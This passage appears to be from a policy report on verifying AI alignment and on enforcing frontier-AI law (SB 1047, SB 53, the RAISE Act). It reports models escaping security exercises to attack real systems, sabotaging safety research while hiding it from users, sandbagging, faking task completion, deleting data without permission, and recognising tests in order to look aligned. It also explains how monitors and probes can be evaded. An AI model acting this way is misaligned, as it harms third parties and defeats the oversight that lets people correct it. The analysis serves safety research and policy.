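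Whether 300 failures in a million answers is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. That rate would be excellent for wrong dates but unacceptable for attempts to escape human control, and premise 3 is about a failure that needs to happen only once.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. At that rate, someone who ran 10,000 such exercises would have about an 80% chance of seeing no incident.

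Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. Both rates are correct, but they differ by a factor of about 2,500 because most of the extra transcripts gave the model little or no opportunity to break into anything. A model's failure rate depends on the range of situations it is in, so the 3/n rule works only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet in use.

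Failures may not be rare in some situations. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations.

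### Different goals, same behaviour

More tests won't show how a model behaves outside testing if it behaves differently whenever it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, extends the earlier point that different goals can produce the same observed behaviour. A model's policy gives the probability of each action, given the conversation so far and any clue that the conversation might be a test. If two policies differ only in how they respond to conversations or clues that the tests do not contain, no way of scoring the results can distinguish them.

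This is nearly true by definition, since the theorem assumes that two such policies exist. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the bad one. The new element is z, which means that a tester who covers every kind of task can still miss the bad policy if the tests have something in common that real use lacks.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, the safe path always has blue guardrails. The first agent avoids lava whatever it sees. The second takes the safe path when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, so the dangerous agent looked slightly safer. In a simulated "real world" where guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in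 48%.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer with one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. On new questions, it chose the right label every time. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave no valid label in two thirds of them. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that tests reveal little about the underlying policy. More encouragingly, the result also suggests that a tester who rephrased a few prompts would have noticed that something was wrong, though a more capable model would presumably handle rewording better.

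A model can only behave differently in tests to the extent that it can tell them from real use. Santos-Grueiro expresses this as V ≤ √(2I), where V is the largest difference in how often any behaviour occurs in the two settings, and I is the amount of information the model's observations contain about which setting it is in. Making tests more realistic is therefore worthwhile, because it lowers I and so limits how large V can be. For example, if I is 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests.

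### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test is weak evidence of alignment if most misaligned models recognise the test and pass it for that reason. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned, that 90% of these pass because they recognise the test, and that 99% of aligned models pass. Out of 1,000 models, 90 misaligned and 891 aligned ones would pass. The probability that a model that passes is misaligned is therefore 90 in 981, or about 9.2%, only slightly lower than the 10% before the test.

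A failure is much more informative than a pass. Ten misaligned models and nine aligned ones fail, so a model that fails has a 53% chance of being misaligned.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the 90%. If only 20% of misaligned models passed, a pass would cut the probability of misalignment to about 2.2%. Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem, because a model that recognised the test once will probably recognise it again.

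Nobody can measure that 90% directly, because nobody has a set of models known to be misaligned in the relevant way. Researchers instead measure evaluation awareness, which is how often ordinary models detect that they are being tested.

### How often models recognise a test

Most current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Researchers can count how often it mentions a possible test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that psychologists also have to deal with people who know they are in an experiment.

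In February 2026 Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*. According to the LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo declined because it had seen so much evaluation awareness in early versions that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

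Anthropic released the model, and the company's *System Card* (2026) calls it well aligned. Anthropic had other evidence, including reports from pilot users, a review of the training data and experiments on the model's internals. It also checked for sandbagging. According to the company's description, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts and a researcher read the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic conceded that subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words "could easily go undetected".

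UK AISI has tried to solve the problem by making tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company. The set-up imitated the coding assistant Claude Code. Another model played the human user and supplied the results when the assistant ran a tool. The tasks were safety research that the assistant could have sabotaged by quietly doing it badly.

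To check the realism, they ran everyday tasks through the same set-up, showed models one of the resulting transcripts beside one from real use, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If no model could do better than that, no behaviour could be more than 24 percentage points more common in real use than in these tests, because a model whose behaviour differed by more could use the difference to guess better. (A model that wanted to hide its skill at spotting tests could, of course, guess badly on purpose.)

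The models detected much more easily that the sabotage tasks were tests. Everyday work rarely involves such sensitive decisions, so a task that does looks like a test no matter how realistic the setting is. This problem will be hard to remove, because the situations that matter most for premise 3 almost never occur in ordinary use.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people read a sample of these and found only false alarms. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it would not be caught.

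Later measurements of evaluation awareness vary widely. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discusses another measurement, in which Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating a situation as a test, then judged whether those signs were connected with a choice it made.

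| Model | Source | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Souly and colleagues | Model mentions that it might be in a test, with reasoning switched on | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | Souly and colleagues | The same | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one version | Apollo's tests, in OpenAI's system card | Model's words show awareness of an alignment evaluation | 43% |
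| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo's tests, in OpenAI's system card | The same | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI's tests, in OpenAI's system card | Model shows awareness in two kinds of sabotage test | 3.2% and 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's tests, in cheema | Internal signs of awareness connect with a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | UK AISI | Model considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

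These figures don't form a trend, because each tester counted something different. GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 3.2%, 9% or 16%, depending on the test. A model that considers whether it is being tested also doesn't necessarily believe that it is, let alone behave better because of it. Souly and colleagues often saw a model raise the possibility, carry on with the task, and later reason as if the situation were real.

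### Whether awareness changes behaviour

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing the chain of thought of a model called o3. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and a later model, Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

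So awareness of being tested does make models look better than they are. In the o3 experiment it roughly halved the rate of misbehaviour, but an ordinary test would still have caught o3 breaking the rules about once in every eight tries. Testers can measure and allow for an error of that size, at least in a model whose reasoning they can edit. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic published figures for how common awareness was but little or nothing about how much it changed the model's behaviour, which is what a reader of the system card most needs to know.

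Believing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a security exercise. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. That seems right, since a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can harm real people.

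Newer Claude models behaved better when UK AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Their dispute is a real case of the problem Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes, because both explanations predict the same good behaviour in a test.

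### Tests that predicted real use

The case for trusting tests has also strengthened in some respects. In July 2026, as the table shows, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation much less often than a version of GPT-5.5 had. Apollo found no evidence that the new model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The model's accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly.

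Apollo's most reassuring finding may be that the model was bad at guessing what the tests were for. In one assessment of sandbagging, it was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that suspects it is being tested but misjudges what the test measures will find it hard to give the false impression it needs to pass, so many misaligned models that recognise a test might still fail it. That would lower the 90% figure in the worked example.

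The fall in spoken awareness is harder to interpret. OpenAI says the model may be less aware of tests, or its awareness may be less visible. Apollo found a fall, but in OpenAI's own measurements on a set of alignment tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did.

METR (2026) wrote that if future models showed far fewer faults, it might become *more* worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR took some comfort from the faults that it and OpenAI had found, because open and reported misbehaviour was a good sign about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse. METR argues that behaviour before release cannot show whether a model has improved or only become better at avoiding detection. It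 says outsiders need deep access to the company's internal systems to settle that question.

OpenAI also has a method that nearly removes the clues that a model is being tested. The company takes real conversations from its staff's coding work, cuts each off partway, and has a new model continue from there while another model simulates the results of any tools it uses. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect. OpenAI found hardly any reasoning about grading or monitoring in these simulations.

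In the simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took severely unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model in actual use by its staff. This is good evidence that tests can provide some information about real behaviour. However, the method can only replay the kinds of work that people already give to models, and nobody has records of a superintelligence at work.

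### Auditors and planted flaws

Researchers can also test an inspection method by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' known mistakes. Four teams that did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three found it, with methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internals. The fourth team had access to neither and did not find the goal.

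Experiments like this come closest to measuring the 90% in the worked example. If auditors caught three quarters of misaligned models and cleared 99% of aligned ones, a clean audit would lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 2.7%. Four teams and one model are far too few to support a figure like that, but this kind of inspection is clearly more informative than a test that most misaligned models pass.

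In a less encouraging exercise that UK AISI published in December 2025, auditors tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ordinary ones. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

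In both exercises, people had planted the flaws. The auditors in Anthropic's experiment succeeded partly because they could search the training data, where the flaw had left traces. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such traces, although no designer would have tried to hide it.

### Reading a model's reasoning and internals

A model's chain of thought is currently the most useful thing an inspector can read. When UK AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage of safety research had already begun, the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of the runs where it did so, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not mention it to the user. UK AISI also found that automated monitors with access to the model's reasoning remained effective, while monitors with access only to its actions were much less reliable.

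Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on the model continuing to reason openly, and UK AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI tests whether a model can control its own reasoning text on request, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.3% of the time, which is still very low but roughly three times as high.

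Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes words. To build a detector called a probe, they collect activations from prompts that resemble tests and from prompts that don't, then fit a simple formula that separates the two. Anthropic used probes on Mythos Preview, along with a tool that translates activations into words. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found evaluation awareness that the model never mentioned in 6.5% of cases, and awareness that it did mention in 0.8%. Someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed most of it. Using a newer technique that turns activations into written explanations, researchers found unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

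Apollo Research argues that outside testers should therefore have access to activations and to the tools that companies use to suppress evaluation awareness. It also says that they must assume such awareness is always present and materially affects any test that relies on behaviour alone. As a rule of caution this is sensible, though as a description it goes beyond the evidence, given how badly models did at spotting UK AISI's everyday tasks. (Apollo tests models for a living, so it has an interest in better access, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.)

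Probes have a more basic limitation as a way of verifying alignment. Researchers can build a probe for evaluation awareness because they can write as many test-like and ordinary prompts as they want. To build one for alignment in the same way, they would need activations from systems known to be aligned and systems known to be misaligned. They can approximate this by planting flaws in models, but then the probe may learn to detect only planted flaws. Santos-Grueiro thinks evidence from inside the model is necessary, but accepts that nobody has yet shown how to tell whether an internal feature represents robust alignment or a superficial habit.

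Still, researchers could not have detected unspoken awareness from models' words alone. Supporters of a halt who treat the failures of behavioural tests as failures of all inspection overlook this progress. Opponents of a halt can reasonably expect more progress, but they can't yet point to a method that reads a model's goals.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

Much of the reassurance in recent assessments comes from models' limited capabilities. In November 2025 Apollo examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reported that it sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks, broke rules or denied what it had done. Apollo still judged that the model was probably incapable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and it would not apply to a superintelligence.

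Some methods for catching sandbagging also become less effective. Testers can try to bring out a hidden ability by training the model on examples of the task done well, as UK AISI's auditors did. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires people who can supply the examples. If a system could find kinds of security flaw that no human had thought of, nobody could write the training data needed to reveal that ability.

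Developers will probably fill the gap with other AI systems, and have already begun to. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the software used for their own evaluations. IAPS worries that a misaligned model could sabotage the tools meant to test it. Companies can reduce this risk by having a different, more trusted model do the work, but a trusted model that is capable enough will be harder to find as the systems under test become more capable.

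None of this proves that verification will fail for a superintelligence, and some tests have worked. For example, simulations correctly predicted how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave at work. But these successes involve models that mostly write down their reasoning and whose mistakes people can still recognise. Premise 1 is about systems far more capable than people, and no tester has yet shown that passing a test would be good evidence that such a system is aligned.

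## Enforceability: whether a rule must rest on verified safety

If premise 1 is true, premise 2 implies that no regulator could enforce a law permitting only safe systems. But few safety laws require anyone to identify what is safe. Police officers cannot tell which drivers are about to crash, so legislators set a speed limit, which officers can enforce with a radar gun. The limit saves lives even though some people drive dangerously at 30 miles an hour and others drive safely at 90.

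In this report, a rule is enforceable if an inspector can detect a breach and prove it to a court. A speed limit meets this definition, but a rule to "drive safely" mostly doesn't, at least before a crash. A rule can be enforceable whether or not obeying it keeps anyone safe.

### Four rules for one model

A hypothetical company called Tarn wants to train a new model and sell access to it. The model will be misaligned, but nobody at Tarn knows this. It will behave well in every test and try to take control of Tarn's computers once it has a good enough chance. A government could apply any of four kinds of rule to Tarn.

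The rule could require the system to be safe. An inspector then has to judge the model itself, using the same tests and partial views of its internals that Tarn has, and the model passes. If it later does harm, the inspector can easily prove the breach, just as a court can convict a murderer whom nobody could have identified beforehand. Even this rule can therefore be enforced after the harm, but that doesn't help if, as in premise 3, the first breach is an irreversible catastrophe.

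The government could instead require a convincing safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The inspector checks that the evidence exists and looks for gaps in the reasoning. The inspector has to judge whether Tarn's safety case is convincing, but doesn't need to know whether the model is in fact safe. Tarn breaks the rule if it releases the model without approval, which is easy to prove. The protection this gives depends on the inspector's standards. Tarn's model will be approved if the inspector accepts a good test record. But an inspector who demands something close to verified alignment will refuse it and, if premise 1 is true, every other superintelligence too, so the rule will work as a halt.

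A procedural rule would require Tarn to run certain tests, protect the model's weights from theft, and report incidents, rather than to achieve a particular result. The inspector compares Tarn's logs and reports with what its staff did, without having to assess the model. Tarn does everything the rule requires, so the model passes.

Finally, the government could limit inputs, for instance by banning the use of more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Inspectors would check chips, electricity use and training records. (Whether they could find all of these is the subject of premise 4.) The limit prevents Tarn from building its model if training requires more computation than is allowed. But if Tarn has found a more efficient way to train the model and stays under the limit, the model is legal even though nobody has examined it.

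| Rule | What the inspector checks | What proves a breach | Dangerous model that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system must be safe | The model's behaviour and internals | Harm, once it has happened | One that behaves well until after its release |
| The developer must present a convincing safety case | The argument and its evidence | Release without approval | One whose test results satisfy a lenient inspector |
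| The developer must follow stated procedures | Test logs, security, incident reports | A missing test or an unreported incident | One that passes every required test |
| The developer must stay below a limit on inputs | Chips, electricity use, training records | A training run above the limit | One that needs less computation than the limit |

Only the rule that the system must be safe depends on verified safety. The other rules are easier to enforce because they don't concern alignment, but this also means that a misaligned model can satisfy them.

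### California's "positive safety determination"

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill to regulate the model itself, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), or SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or that were likely to perform as well as such models. Before training one, a developer would have had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

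The bill defined hazardous capabilities by the harm they would make much easier to cause. These harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human.

So the determination was mainly about what a model could do, not what its goals were. That should have made it easier than verifying alignment, but ruling out a capability requires an upper bound on what the model can do, and tests mostly supply a lower one. As one way around this, the bill let a developer make the determination if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had a determination. A company training the most capable model in the world could not use that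 route.

A developer that made the determination had to certify its basis under penalty of perjury. A coalition of business groups objected that this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they would have to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had certified it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its 2024 analysis of the bill, replied that the coalition had misread the text, which only required a developer to determine *whether* it could make the determination. A developer that could not make it was still allowed to train the model after taking other precautions, such as securing the weights, building a way to shut the model down and writing a safety and security protocol.

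The committee read the text correctly, but it also wrote that most developers would probably be unable to make the determination before training, so the bill would mostly have regulated them through procedures. Even then, developers would have had to make some judgment about the model, because the bill prohibited them from training or releasing one that still posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

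Legislators then weakened the determination in stages. Under a provision added by March, a developer that made an honest mistake would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the bill's other requirements. The California Legislature's text of 16 April 2024 renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so that no developer had to attempt it.

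In its June 2024 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model that did not yet exist, and reasoned that if models above a certain size are inherently risky, it makes little sense to exempt some of them. Every covered developer would have to write a protocol and assess the risks, and from 2028 would need a certificate from an outside auditor.

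The committee kept and tightened the restriction on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text said developers must "refrain" from releasing such a model, which arguably required them only to try. The committee proposed a plain prohibition instead.

The last major revision, in August, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care." Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that the standard changed because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care means doing what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, so a court can apply the standard to a developer's conduct without knowing whether the model is safe. The same amendments removed the penalty of perjury and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to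 public safety.

### Whether anyone could have certified honestly

Opponents said the bill demanded the impossible, and researchers at Caltech wrote that it was "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no possible use of a model would cause catastrophic harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agrees but points out that the bill never required such a guarantee. When the Caltech researchers wrote, the standard was reasonable assurance, which under the bill's text did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". No one could have gone to prison for an honest mistake either, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement.

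A developer could honestly have certified a weak model by comparing it with an even safer one, so the claim that nobody could honestly have certified a model is too strong. For a frontier model, the difficulty was knowing what evidence would be enough. The original bill treated a determination as unreasonable if the developer ignored weaknesses in its testing that a comparable developer or a recognised testing body had identified. Since then, leading companies have described in their system cards how models recognise tests and how the companies' tests can miss hidden abilities. A developer relying on the same kinds of test might therefore find it harder to make a reasonable determination today than in 2024.

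Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". His objection was not about certification, so the veto is poor evidence for premise 2. The earlier removal of the determination is better evidence, although industry lobbying may also have contributed to it.

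### Rules about conduct and honesty

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in 2025. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to National Law Review. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also provides for confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

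New York has moved in the same direction. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 removed this prohibition and the requirement for a yearly independent audit. The amended law mostly requires developers to publish and report.

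The amended act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A prosecutor can enforce this by comparing a company's public statements with its internal records. In a letter quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed SB 1047's similar requirement that companies adopt a safety protocol of their own design and be honest about it. Such rules work well against a company that knows its model is dangerous and hides it, but they do nothing about Tarn, which is honestly mistaken.

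An early dispute over SB 53 shows that procedural rules can also be hard to enforce. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an accusation that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the company's own framework therefore required special safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

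OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model could not do this, but it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability.

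A procedural rule is therefore only as easy to check as the condition that triggers it. If a law requires testing for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, an inspector can look up the number. A law that requires safeguards once a model can work independently for long periods is harder to check, because someone has to judge what the model can do, which brings back part of the original verification problem. Legislators can avoid this by using triggers that inspectors can measure, but the law will then sometimes require safeguards for models that don't need them.

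Another incident exposed a gap in SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during an internal test of their hacking ability. KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Legislators could close the gap by requiring developers to report every unauthorised intrusion by their models. Inspectors could often check these reports against the victims' records. Hugging Face, for example, had detected the intrusion itself.

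The fines are also small. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and its duties for large developers apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine costs such a company less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The first version of SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the non-labour cost of developing the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. Higher fines would make companies follow procedures more carefully, but they wouldn't make the procedures better at detecting misalignment.

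### Whether officials can keep refusing

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that officials would refuse dangerous projects, even with the legal power to do so. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a single international institute allowed to do AI research that is banned for everyone else. They fear that its leaders would see approving research as part of their job. The leaders might have to reject every one of thousands of proposals over several decades, while scientists promised them a cure for cancer. The same worry applies to an authority that reviews safety cases.

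Yudkowsky and Soares support this with two disasters from 1986. They write that the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a dangerous test because it had already been aborted three times and aborting it a fourth time would have been embarrassing. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays, and the crew died. They conclude that "three delays seems to be the human limit."

Yudkowsky and Soares's own notes undermine the counting. The earlier tests at Chernobyl took place in 1982, 1984 and 1985, so the operators had not called off one planned test three times in a row. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on a delay to the 1986 test itself, after which the operators expected to lose their jobs if they failed to run it. NASA postponed Challenger's launch three times and scrubbed it once, but they leave out one postponement because a different mission had caused it. Two cases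 chosen because they ended in accidents could not establish a limit anyway. NASA delayed the previous shuttle flight, by Columbia, more than three times before it flew safely in January 1986.

The two cases also involve different failures. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets correctly warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals, but managers overruled them and NASA launched anyway. At Chernobyl, the operators did not know that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. That is closer to premise 1, in which people run a machine whose danger they cannot see. In both cases, though, the people who made the decision were running the project, and an independent regulator would not have had the same reasons to go ahead.

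Independent regulators sometimes refuse products they cannot judge. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, began blocking the approval of thalidomide because she found the evidence for its safety inadequate. She kept it off the American market for more than a year despite repeated pressure from its manufacturer, although she did not know at first that it caused severe birth defects. Reports from Europe then proved her right. An official who refused to allow a superintelligence might have to hold out for decades and might never get that kind of confirmation.

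The argument is stronger without the history. If an official reviews 3,000 dangerous proposals and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. It is pessimistic to assume that every proposal is dangerous and that the mistakes are independent, but even a careful official can fail if the job requires thousands of correct refusals and one error is fatal.

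This is a good reason to prefer rules that leave officials little to decide, such as a complete ban or a fixed limit on computation that still allows smaller models. Under either rule, companies could still spend decades asking legislators for exemptions or repeal, and could promise the same cures. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are less confident about this part of their case, since they have spent their careers studying machine intelligence, not bureaucracies.

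### The same doubt, the opposite conclusion

Some people agree that nobody can certify a model as safe, and conclude that governments should not regulate its development. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can ensure that it will never help someone do harm. If the law demanded such a guarantee, companies could comply only by keeping the full model to themselves and selling access through a tightly controlled service. The few people with full access would then have a great advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

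Howard would regulate how people use AI. Governments could set rules for high-risk uses such as medicine, require operators to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories, where someone might turn a model's advice into a weapon. People who caused harm would be liable. An inspector can enforce much of this without judging whether the model is safe, for instance by checking what software controls a water plant.

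Howard's comparison with a pen works for misuse, but a pen cannot be misaligned. The proposal also relies on the claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do no harm until someone uses them. That claim is hard to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face, because one of the models responsible was unreleased and OpenAI was only testing it. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside developers' laboratories, and the distinction between regulating use and regulating development would mostly disappear.

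The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson attacked the positive safety determination in a 2024 post on steve.blog. He thinks that training an AI is more like raising a teenager than engineering a machine, and that it is absurd to promise a teenager will be "safe" before you start parenting. He adds, "We cannot regulate the product if we cannot understand the product."

That sentence is very close to premise 2, and Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with it. They would infer that nobody should build the product, while Jurvetson infers that governments should leave its builders alone. They differ because of premise 3, which the teenager comparison obscures, since one badly behaved teenager, like one collapsed bridge, can do only limited damage.

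In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026), a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of several technology companies, argues that no test before release can cover every task, tool and setting a model will encounter, since some of the tools may not exist yet. Stoica therefore proposes using testing only as a baseline. After release, independent assessors would keep examining how systems behave in real use, investigators would study incidents, and developers would be held accountable for harm. Obligations would grow with a system's impact and autonomy, and companies that monitored their systems in good faith and fixed problems quickly would get some legal protection.

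This approach would work well for failures that start small. If a model sometimes deletes customers' files, assessors can spot the pattern and make the developer fix it before anything worse happens. The approach would work less well for a misaligned model that behaves properly until it is ready to do serious damage, because there might be no small incidents to investigate.

Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible damage grows. Suppose Tarn is worth $100 billion and its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but no court can collect more than Tarn has, so Tarn expects to pay at most $100 million. Its financial incentive to prevent the disaster is therefore only a hundredth of what it should be. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap for ordinary disasters, but not for human extinction.

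The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* starts from doubts about testing similar to Stoica's but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Some dangerous abilities may appear only once a model is in use, and someone might steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release. Further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. The centre therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development begins. Inspectors could enforce the definition if it were based on something they could measure. The guarantees would raise the same problem as SB 1047, because developers would have to vouch for models that did not yet exist.

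### Whether only a prohibition is enforceable

Regulators can enforce some rules without verifying alignment. They can prove that a company skipped a required test, concealed an incident, lied about a risk or released a model without approval. The claim that only a prohibition is enforceable is therefore false if taken literally.

Premise 2 is narrower than that claim because it covers only rules that permit nothing but safe systems, and it is close to true by definition. A regulator could still enforce such a rule by refusing every system it did not recognise as safe, but if premise 1 is true, it would have to refuse every superintelligence.

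A prohibition can also be hard to enforce. If a law bans only superintelligence itself, an inspector has to decide whether a given system qualifies, and a capable system might hide its abilities. Testing for superintelligence would be difficult for the same reasons as testing for alignment. Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium avoids this problem by covering large training runs and computer clusters. In practice, an enforceable prohibition is a limit on inputs, set low enough that its supporters expect nobody to reach superintelligence below it. Like any limit on inputs, it fails if someone builds a superintelligence with less computation than expected.

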